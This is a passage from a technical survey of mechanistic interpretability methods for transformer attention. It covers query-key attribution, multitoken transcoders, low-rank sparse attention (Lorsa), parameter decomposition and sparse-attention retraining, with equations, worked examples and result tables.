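Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, went further and built a circuit with both neurons and attention heads. They studied how the 16-layer model Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". To test whether a neuron affects this choice through a particular head, they changed the neuron's activation twice. The second time, they kept the value that the head reads at the neuron's position unchanged. Any part of the effect that then disappeared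 must have passed through that head.

The final circuit has 18 neurons and one head:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, detect plural nouns and pass this information on.
2. A head in layer 13 carries it from the subject to the last word before the verb.
3. Eight neurons at that last word, in layers 14 and 15, adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Some of them oppose the correct form.

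Setting the circuit's activations to their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from a matching sentence, with a singular subject instead of a plural one or the reverse, produced 83% of the change that switching to that sentence would cause. Intervening on the head and all the neurons in those layers and positions gave only slightly higher figures, 83% and 88%. The circuit also worked on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, with figures of 73% and 82%. The head's contribution to agreement is also simple, since one direction in its output accounts for nearly all of it.

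The link between neurons and heads can change during training. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information from these neurons. The head in layer 13 later became the most important, though the model's accuracy hardly changed. Many of the same neurons stayed relevant, so a description of a neuron could remain correct even after an account of its circuit became outdated.

Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and don't regard it as complete. It omits a weaker route through another head, and it fails when an adverb follows the phrase. It also includes no neurons before layer 13 at the last word, where the head's query forms. The circuit therefore explains what the head copies from the subject and how later neurons use it, but not why the head attends to the subject.

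## Breaking attention into units that connect to feedforward features

To explain why the head in Pythia-1B reads from the subject, researchers would have to break its query-key score into interpretable parts. They can do this without changing the model's weights because the score is a product of two sums. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used this fact to add attention patterns to attribution graphs. Other researchers train substitutes for attention layers, like the transcoders used for feedforward layers, or split the weights of both kinds of layer into parts of the same type.

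### Expanding the query-key score

Kamath and colleagues begin by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. The residual stream at the reading position $i$ is then

$$x_i = \sum_p f_p(i)\, d_p + b + r_i,$$

where $b$ is the SAE's constant bias and $r_i$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The position $j$ that the head may read from has a sum of the same form. Multiplying out the two sums in the query-key score gives one term for every pair of parts. The term for a pair of features is the product of their two activations and a factor that depends only on the weights. The remaining terms have a bias or an error on at least one side. All the terms together add up exactly to the score, and the researchers list them by size.

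For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions Aunt Mary Sue. When it later reaches "Aunt Mary" again, it continues with "Sue". The table below shows the features that Kamath and colleagues found in the heads responsible, but the numbers are invented. Each feature's activation is in brackets, and the last factor in each product comes from the weights.

| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (1) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
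|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

The score is 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 4.3, and nearly all of it comes from two independent matches. One is a match to whatever followed "Mary" before, and the other is to the name of any aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real model, where the mixed pairs contributed little.

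### Linking attention scores to attribution graphs

A score explains where a head reads, but not whether that matters for the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compute how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. For a feature $s$ at position $j$ and a feature $t$ at position $i$ one layer later, the contribution of one head is

$$f_s\, f_t\, \big(d_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s\big)\, A_{ij}.$$

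The formula works only if each connection crosses a single attention layer. Too many paths through attention heads link features that are further apart, so the researchers place SAE features at every layer instead of using transcoders alone.

Kamath and colleagues were able to account for attention partly because they used SAE features instead of transcoders, but this made their account of feedforward layers more complicated. With transcoders, the path through a feedforward layer is linear and its weights are the same for every text. With SAE features before and after the layer, the path runs through all of the layer's original neurons, so the strength of a connection may hold only for the prompt in question. They had tried two designs that keep the transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up in the residual stream until error terms dominated the graphs.

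### Names, opposites and correct answers

The method supplies the missing half of the "Aunt Sally" example. Some heads copy "Aunt" to the first "Sally" because a query feature for first names matches a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in 3–10% of the model's heads, without changing those heads' other inputs. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

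They needed so many heads because other heads compensate for the ones they change. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, fewer than half as many were enough. Circuits of attention heads therefore have the same kind of redundancy as the six neurons for "an" in Llama.

In another prompt, the model gives the opposite of the French word "petit" (small). A few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and a query feature for opposites helps direct them. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began offering synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

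Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in a group of "concordance" heads and lowers it in a group of "discordance" heads, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. Each group then writes a different signal for the answer to the residual stream. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Surprisingly, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. These heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers that are five apart matches the key feature for "5".

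In this case, attention makes the comparison itself, in the query-key product, as well as delivering information to feedforward layers. A circuit made only of neurons or transcoder features would therefore leave out the central step.

These interventions are good evidence because they change only what determines the attention pattern. But they cover a few hand-picked prompts in one proprietary model, and Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to play other roles in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that could help with this problem. Researchers can use it to study attention heads as they already study features, by looking at how they behave across a wide range of texts.

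Several parts of the explanation are still missing:

- The terms add up to the score before the softmax, so they do not directly explain why one position wins over the others. A head may read from a word because a negative term rules out its main competitor. The terms for the competitor show this, but someone has to look for them by hand.
- Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions in the text. The score then depends on the distance between words as well as on features. Kamath and colleagues did not study how position affects induction.
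- Error terms can hide where a feature comes from. In the question about the end of the Second World War, heads look for a "correct answer" feature at "1945", but errors obscure how the model worked out that 1945 is correct.

### Anthropic's wide replacement layer

Query-key attribution explains the model's heads, which may not be the best units of analysis. The attention superposition hypothesis is that a model spreads one attention operation over several heads and mixes several operations in one head, as it may do with features and neurons. If so, any single head's attention pattern is partly the result of unrelated operations.

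Anthropic's first attempt to separate these operations was an attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe it in a report on preliminary work. To keep each head simple, they added a penalty of the form

$$\big( \|W_Q^\top W_K\|_* \; \|W_O W_V\|_* \big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1.$$

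The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it grows with the number of independent directions the matrix uses. An example with $\beta = 0.75$ and singular values of 1 shows why the exponent must lie in this range.

| Operation | Penalty with one head | Penalty with separate one-dimensional heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated rules, such as promoting "mind" at "in" after an earlier "keep" | $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} = 2.8$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
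| Induction that matches on three features and copies four | $(3 \times 4)^{0.75} = 6.4$ | $12 \times 1 = 12$ |

The penalty thus favours splitting unrelated rules but keeping induction together. An exponent below 1/2 would keep the unrelated rules together, and one above 1 would split induction.

Training produced some heads for specific rules and some that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this was most likely because they had not optimised the training well. They found it hard to train many heads efficiently, and they had many design choices but no clear measure for comparing them. They still think the approach could work, but they turned to simpler experiments that each address one part of the problem.

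One of these uses multitoken transcoders, which detect features at each position, move their activations to other positions, and write the result there. Each feature's activations move according to its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

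When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. This is fairly good evidence that attention operations are spread over several heads. They also seem to be spread over layers, since an SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs.

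Multitoken transcoders can also do part of a feedforward layer's computation. When Jermyn and colleagues trained them to predict the residual stream after a whole block, many features read only from their own position, as neurons do. But the transcoders use the original heads' attention patterns, so they cannot explain why a head attends to a given word.

The researchers tried to explain the patterns with QK diagonalization, which learns query and key features in pairs and lets each query feature interact only with its paired key feature. With 100 active features on each side, the score would be a sum of 100 terms instead of 10,000. In the "Mary Sue" example, the method would keep the terms 3.0 and 1.0 and drop the other two.

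So far, the method has not accurately reproduced real attention patterns with a small number of one-dimensional pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of what the method reproduced, however many features the researchers added. The researchers suspect that attention patterns can't be reduced to a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs, and have begun testing pairs with more dimensions.

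### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, succeeded in training a wide replacement layer by simplifying only half of each head. In low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, a head copies a single number from each position and writes it in a single direction:

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{TopK}} z^h_i\, w^h_o.$$

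Here $w_v^h$ is the direction that head $h$ reads, and $w_o^h$ is the direction it writes. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations $z^h_i$ contribute at each position. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{y}_i$ and the output of the original attention layer. Lorsa therefore approximates an attention layer in the way that a transcoder approximates a feedforward layer, and each Lorsa head, like a transcoder feature, has one activation and one output direction.

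The queries and keys have more than one dimension. When He and colleagues made them smaller than those of the original heads, accuracy dropped sharply, which fits Anthropic's difficulties with one-dimensional pairs. To save parameters, He and colleagues let groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share query and key weights.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
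| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Different sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters of the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters of the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa thus has about a thousand times as many heads as Llama, but only eight times as many attention patterns. A group of Lorsa heads with shared weights is almost the same as one ordinary head whose output dimensions switch on and off separately. Heads in a group often have related functions, but sometimes they have no clear connection. It is uncertain whether such heads are really separate units.

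Lorsa heads were about as readable as SAE features. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads combine the work of several original heads. For instance, one performs induction only for the word "you", a function that two heads in layer 5 of Pythia share almost equally. Its queries respond to a current word such as "thank" or "with", and its keys respond to a "you" that came right after the same word.

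Another example relates to the addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about each number to the final position. The heads for the first number indicate that it lies between 27 and 43, that its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and that its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The addition neurons identified by Feucht and colleagues would need this kind of input. Researchers could test whether these heads and neurons form one circuit by removing single Lorsa heads and checking which addition neurons change.

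A later version of the study, presented at ICLR (He et al., 2026), also reports induction heads that work on characters instead of whole tokens. It describes a toy transformer in which learned sparse parts revealed clean circuits for the whole model.

Researchers have not yet been able to use Lorsa to explain how attention heads in different layers work together. Induction depends on an earlier head that prepares the keys for a later one, but in early attempts, He and colleagues found no Lorsa heads that combine in this way. Such combinations may span layers in a way that replacing each layer separately can't capture. Lorsa also makes its largest errors on much the same tokens as SAEs trained on the same attention layer, and the errors point in similar directions, which suggests that both methods miss the same part of the computation.

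### Attention outputs fill fewer dimensions

Most Lorsa heads never became active at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, offer an explanation. They measured how many dimensions the output of a layer really uses. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the sum of all singular values, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

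Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.9, or 63% of the available dimensions. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models, the effective rank was about 60% for the outputs of attention layers and about 90% for those of feedforward layers. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the output's effect on the loss took 39% of the dimensions for attention and 95% for the feedforward layer.

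Learned units usually start out pointing in random directions. An attention layer's output has low rank, so much of each random direction lies where there is almost nothing to reconstruct, and many units may stay dead, meaning they never become useful. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted the starting directions to the dimensions that the layer uses. Together with a change to the optimiser, this reduced the share of dead features from 87% to less than 1% in an SAE with one million features. In Lorsa, a similar start greatly reduced the number of dead heads and improved accuracy. The researchers note that they have shown only a correlation between low rank and dead units.

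Lorsa's training also started with queries and keys copied from the original heads, which makes it harder to tell whether the trained units come from the model or from this starting point. In the experiments on Gemma 3 4B, transcoders that started from the neurons had far more features resembling neurons than those that did not, at about the same accuracy. Lorsa heads may likewise stay close to the original attention heads. To find out, researchers could train Lorsa from several starting points and keep only the heads that appear every time.

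### Replacing both kinds of layer

Once attention is broken into units that each have one activation and one output direction, those units can appear in the same graph as transcoder features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) took an early step by joining transcoders with the value-output part of attention. With attention patterns fixed, every path through such a model is linear, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to trace a circuit. The paper also examined single features that help to form an attention pattern.

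OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has since combined Lorsa and transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that the website Neuronpedia can generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. According to the website's labels, the Lorsa layers have about 16,000 heads each, with 64 active at a time.

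In these graphs, circles stand for transcoder features and triangles for Lorsa heads. The example is the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues had found neurons for "Texas" and "say Austin" in Llama, but their circuit contained no attention units. The new graph includes these units, which carry information between words.

For each triangle, the site also lists the features that contribute most to its attention score, in pairs and individually. A feature's individual contribution is the sum of its contributions with each partner. In the "Mary Sue" example, the query feature "Mary" would contribute 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2. Users can therefore follow a circuit from a feedforward feature to the attention pattern it helps form, which earlier public graphs did not allow.

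The announcement gives no figures for how well the replacement model matches Qwen3-1.7B, so it is hard to say how much of the original model such a graph explains. Errors are a greater concern here than with transcoders alone. If the replacement model runs by itself, an error in one attention layer changes the input to the next feedforward layer, whose substitute then adds another error. Error terms prevent this buildup, but the graph can't trace what they contain.

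Suppose 95% of the influence at each substitute passes through features and 5% comes from an error term. Features would then account for $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the influence on a path through ten transcoders, and $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, if the path also passes through ten Lorsa layers. Real paths can skip many layers through the residual stream, so the loss may be smaller. But Kamath and colleagues gave up similar combinations for Claude because error terms dominated. The loss would be easy to measure for Qwen3-1.7B by computing the replacement score on the same prompts with substitutes for only the feedforward layers, only the attention layers, and both.

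### Mixtures of linear transforms

Another approach is to describe both kinds of layer in the same terms. In 2025, Anthropic introduced sparse mixtures of linear transforms as a replacement for feedforward layers. They have the general form

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t g_t(x)\, M_t\, x,$$

where each $M_t$ is a learned matrix and most of the weights $g_t(x)$ are zero on any one input. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, whereas a transform can turn many input features into as many output features. One matrix could, for example, turn the name of any country into that of its capital, a task for which a transcoder might need a feature for each country.

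According to Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, the transforms replace feedforward layers more faithfully than transcoders and with less computation. The conditions that activate them are about as easy to interpret as those for transcoder features. The transforms describe how one set of features turns into another, so they must be combined with a method that supplies the features, such as SAEs.

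An attention head has a similar form, since it applies the fixed matrix $W_O W_V$ to each earlier position and multiplies the result by an attention weight, so a graph could label each connection with the head or transform that carries it. But an attention weight depends on all the positions the head can read, while $g_t(x)$ depends on only one. Mixtures of linear transforms may make the two kinds of layer look alike in a graph, but they do not make attention patterns easier to explain.

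### Splitting the weights themselves

SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa all learn from activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights, so it can treat every matrix in the model in the same way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to all four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

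$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top.$$

A subcomponent responds to the direction $v_c$ in its input and writes in the direction $u_c$. A separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each position, from 0 to 1. Training keeps the number of necessary subcomponents small and requires the model's predictions to stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary ones is fully or partly switched off. It also searches for the combinations that change the predictions most.

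This requirement rules out some false units. Suppose a matrix passes on its two inputs unchanged, and a decomposition has one subcomponent for each input and a third for when the two are equal. For the input (1, 1), the third alone gives the right output, so the other two seem unnecessary, but turning them on as well doubles the output to (2, 2). The decomposition fails the test, and training removes the duplicate. An SAE or transcoder could keep it, because training never turns on features that the encoder leaves off.

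When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. This is a point in favour of parameter decomposition, since the number of units should depend on the model and not on the size of the dictionary.

On average, 205 of about 10,000 live subcomponents are necessary at each position, counting both attention and feedforward layers. The table shows how well they reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

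| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary ones and random portions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the necessary subcomponents thus lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth. Adding back random portions of the supposedly unnecessary ones recovers almost half of this loss, so together they still matter. The decomposition also fails under a longer search for harmful combinations. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.8 after 20 steps of search, but 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable. Even so, the results show that removing some combinations of subcomponents greatly changes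 the predictions.

They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all the feedforward layers. When each method was trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition gave better predictions for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective.

### Attention units that span heads

Parameter decomposition is most distinctive in attention layers. A model stores the query weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix, so a subcomponent can belong to several heads at once. If $u_a^h$ and $u_b^h$ are the parts of a query and a key subcomponent that belong to head $h$, the score in that head is

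$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_a \sum_b (v_a \cdot x_i)\,(v_b \cdot x_j)\,(u^h_a \cdot u^h_b).$$

This has the same structure as the expansion by Kamath and colleagues, but it uses subcomponents of the weights instead of SAE features and has far fewer terms. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents are in use, which gives at most 720 pairs.

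One pair detects phrases like "it is". The query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and the key subcomponent responds to "it". The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to both "there" and "it". The head patterns thus help distinguish "there is a problem" from "it is a problem".

Most query and key subcomponents have weights in every head of the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this is only weak evidence that behaviours are spread across heads, because a weight may have no effect. They therefore examined three behaviours in more detail, including attention to the previous token, and found that each was spread across heads. Results from Anthropic's multitoken transcoders and from Lorsa agree, so evidence for attention superposition now comes from three quite different methods.

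Feedforward matrices have subcomponents of the same kind, so a circuit can include both types of layer without SAEs or transcoders. The researchers traced circuits for choosing gendered pronouns and closing brackets, and edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. Such an edit is a demanding test of an explanation because it uses the explanation to change the model itself instead of one set of activations.

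### Model sizes and newer attention layers

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies the idea to larger models. It decomposes attention and feedforward matrices in models up to Qwen3-8B, with 32 subcomponents active on average. It links most matrices to the residual stream they read. The input to an attention layer's output matrix already mixes several positions, so the study links that matrix to the residual stream after the attention layer instead.

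*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies its method to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but on that model it compares the method with transcoders on only one feedforward matrix. The table shows the largest model for each method that covers attention.

| Method | Largest model | Part of the model covered |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key attribution | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | All layers, on single prompts |
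| Multitoken transcoders | An 18-layer Anthropic model | One layer at a time |
| Lorsa | Llama 3.1 8B | All attention layers |
| Complete replacement model | Qwen3-1.7B | All attention and feedforward layers |
| Parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | All attention and feedforward layers |
| *Weights Read and Write Features* | Qwen3-8B | Attention and feedforward matrices |

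Most of these methods assume softmax attention, but Qwen3.5 and some other recent models also have linear attention layers. In a simple version of linear attention, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = (q_i \cdot k_j) \prod_{m=j+1}^{i} \gamma_m,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and the key, and each $\gamma_m$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older information fade. The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ can be expanded into pairs of features as before. It even gives the weight directly, without competition between positions.

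The fading factors are harder to handle. If each one is 0.9, a word ten positions back keeps only 35% of its weight. In many designs, the model computes these factors from the words, so explaining why it reads from "hungry" would also require explaining the factors for every word after it. Some layers can also overwrite information stored from earlier words.

Query-key attribution would therefore need additional terms for such layers. Lorsa could be trained to predict their output, but it would use softmax patterns, which these layers don't have. Parameter decomposition is easier to adapt because it needs only weight matrices, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect it to work on any architecture. The experiment on Qwen3.5-27B does not test this, because it was done on a feedforward layer.

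## Retraining attention to be sparse

The methods for taking attention apart work on attention as the model learned it, with every head reading at least a little from every position available to it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues instead retrain finished language models so that each head reads from very few positions. The retrained models predict text almost as well as before. In a small model, they then combine this sparse attention with features learned from the feedforward layers.

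### Gates on attention links

A link is the route by which one head can carry information from one position to another. In ordinary attention, no link ever closes completely, because the softmax gives every position a weight above zero. A penalty on these weights would make them small, but information could still pass. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate $G_{ij}$ to every link, which is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed):

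$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}.$$

The gate uses the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ that the head already computes. It opens 98% of the time when their product is 4, and 2% of the time when it is −4. Because the gates need no new parameters, training can start from the original weights. The random gates disrupt the model at first, but it recovers within a few training steps.

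Gates also let a head attend to nothing. In the original GPT-2, heads in the later layers direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. This is probably because softmax weights must add up to one, so a head without a gate has to attend to something even when no token is useful. In the retrained model, this heavy attention to the first token almost disappears from layer 5 onwards.

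A position can affect the output even when its link is closed, because the gates act after the softmax. GPT-2 divides each query-key product by 8 before the softmax. Suppose a head can read from two positions, with products of 8 and −4. The first link is almost always open and the second almost always closed, but the softmax still splits the weight 0.82 to 0.18, so the head reads from the first position at a strength of 0.82. If the product for the second position falls to −12, that strength rises to 0.92.

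### Closing links while holding the loss

Training looks for the smallest number of open links at which the model's loss $L$ stays at or below a target $\tau$. The expected number of open links, $N$, is the sum of the gate probabilities, so three links with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 count as 1.5. The training problem is

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \big[\, N(\theta) + \lambda\,(L(\theta) - \tau) \,\big],$$

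where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts. While the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and training closes more links. When the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training gives priority to better predictions. The loss of one model jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to close links eased automatically until the model had recovered.

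Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B (seven billion). They also made a preliminary run with Llama 3.2 1B on much longer texts. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, assuming the share of open links counts only positions a head is allowed to read.

| Model | Context in tokens | Original loss | Target loss | Links open | Open links per head at each position |
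|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | – | – | about 0.4% | about 16 |

GPT-2 and OLMo both ended within 0.01 of their target losses. OLMo's loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29, which lowers the typical probability it gives the right token from 0.105 to 0.101. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

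The percentages make the models look more alike than they are. A head in GPT-2 opens a link at about one position in 14, whereas a head in OLMo opens about one at every position. Because OLMo has 1,024 heads, each position still receives about 1,150 links, compared with about ten in GPT-2. A full account of OLMo's attention would still be very long.

Limiting each head to reading from a fixed number of positions, as the TopK rule limits the number of active neurons, would be simpler, but even one link per position would be 14 times GPT-2's average. Imposing such a limit on an already trained model also ruins its predictions.

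Retraining took seven days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100 processor, whereas Gao and colleagues have to train their weight-sparse transformers from scratch. Retraining also changed the feedforward weights in both models, so a description of a neuron in the original OLMo may no longer fit the same neuron in the retrained one.

### Smaller circuits

To find out whether sparse attention makes behaviours easier to trace, Draye and colleagues compared circuits before and after retraining. In one task, the model reads that something lasted "from the year 1363 to 13" and should continue with a number above 63. In another, it reads that Mary and John went to the park and that Mary gave a ball to someone, and should answer "John". OLMo also had to fill in the name of an argument in a function's documentation.

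For each prompt, they replaced the activation of one head at a time with its value on an altered prompt, such as one with the year 1301, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They ranked the heads by this effect and counted how many of the top-ranked heads they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference. They did the same for single links.

Across these tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The difference in heads was larger in a separate copying test, in which GPT-2 is given a string of letters twice and has to supply the last letter. The original model needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the retrained model needed nine, most of which show the clean pattern of an induction head.

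The reduction in links is less impressive than it sounds, because the retrained GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open links than the original. Even a circuit that used all of them would be far smaller than one that used a sizeable fraction of the original model's links. The reduction in heads is better evidence, since the penalty applies to links rather than heads. But it still partly depends on the penalty, because retraining leaves several heads almost inactive.

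### Measuring what one head carries

A sparse attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what that information represents. Meister, Lazov and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier generation of sparse attention in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. On three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between a word and the model's internal representation at that word's position, so a single strong attention link to a position does not mean that the word there mattered. Identifying the features at each end of the link would answer the objection.

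Draye and colleagues did this for GPT-2. They trained one cross-layer transcoder on the original model and another on the retrained one, each with 24,576 features per layer, and built attribution graphs from them. The part of an edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ that depends on one head $h$ is the whole edge minus what remains when $h$ is blocked:

$$E_{s \to t}(h) = f_s\, d_s^\top \big(J - J_{\setminus h}\big)\, e_t.$$

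Here $J_{\setminus h}$ is the frozen Jacobian without the routes that pass through $h$. Instead of a whole head, $h$ can be a query-key pair, which is a single link in one head.

These parts need not add up to the edge. Suppose an edge of 0.8 consists of 0.3 that passes only through head A, 0.1 only through a later head B, and 0.4 through A and then B. Blocking A leaves 0.1, so A's part is 0.7, and blocking B leaves 0.3, so B's part is 0.5. These parts sum to 1.2 rather than 0.8 because the 0.4 that passes through both heads is counted twice. The scores are therefore good for ranking heads but do not divide an edge into separate shares.

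In ten graphs for tasks like those above, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge's attribution scores. With the patterns frozen, a closed link contributes exactly nothing, so the researchers could skip nearly all of the pairs. This cut the time for one graph from several hours to several minutes.

### From "large" to "small"

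The clearest example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the retrained GPT-2 completes with "small". The pruned graph has 82 features, most of which fall into four groups. The first group responds to opposition and comparison. The second responds to size at the word "large" and includes features for "big" and "full". The third responds to text inside quotation marks, and the fourth consists of the output "small" and a few features that promote it.

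The size features connect directly to "small". Five query-key pairs, each in a different head in the later layers, carry 80% of this connection. All five read from "large", write to the final position, and work in parallel. In the original GPT-2, more than 40 heads carry the same share.

Because there were so few pairs, Draye and colleagues could also trace which features shape each pair's query and key, to find out why the heads read from "large". The query depends mainly on the features for quotation marks, which are active at the final position. The key at "large" depends on the features for size and for opposition. So a feedforward feature for opposition helps make the heads read from "large", and their value-output matrices turn "large" into "small" as the heads move the information to the final position.

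Draye and colleagues note that this agrees with Anthropic's query-key attribution of a similar prompt. But their account is based on attribution scores, while the Anthropic researchers also tested their own account by suppressing the feature for opposites. The same test would be easy here. Removing the opposition features from the keys of just these five pairs should make "small" much less likely, and perhaps make a word like "big" more likely.

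The combined analysis covers only GPT-2, because a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B would have cost too much to train. At the time, the largest public one was for a model with two billion parameters. Researchers have since trained them on Qwen3-8B, as in the work on sharing active features between layers, so a well-funded group could now run the combined analysis on OLMo-7B. The result would be harder to interpret than for GPT-2, because OLMo keeps about a hundred times as many links per position.

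The texts were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. The run with Llama suggests that longer texts do not prevent sparse attention. On two tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, the sparse model scored 0.919 and 0.922, against 0.918 and 0.925 for a dense model trained on the same text. But finding one fact in one place needs few links. A harder test would use a task that depends on the whole text, such as counting how often a word occurs. A penalty on links would also be large for the bracket counting that Gao and colleagues found, because it averages over every earlier position.

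### Whether the original model works the same way

Retraining shows that a model with very few links can predict text about as well as the original. Barez and colleagues take the small number of links as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. This goes beyond the evidence, because the original model may still depend on the links that retraining removed.

Draye and colleagues add a distillation loss, which penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the retrained model. They found that it stabilises training, and they include it to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. The loss does not answer the objection above, because it compares only output probabilities and places no constraint on the heads, links or neurons that produce them.

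Their own experiment with two-digit addition shows that two models can give the same answers while appearing to compute them differently. They trained two small transformers, one of them with a penalty on attention links, and both learned to add. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spreads over all positions. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer reads from the two digits above it, and a later layer fetches the carry only when there is one. An explanation of the ordinary model based on the sparse one would describe an algorithm that the ordinary model doesn't visibly follow.

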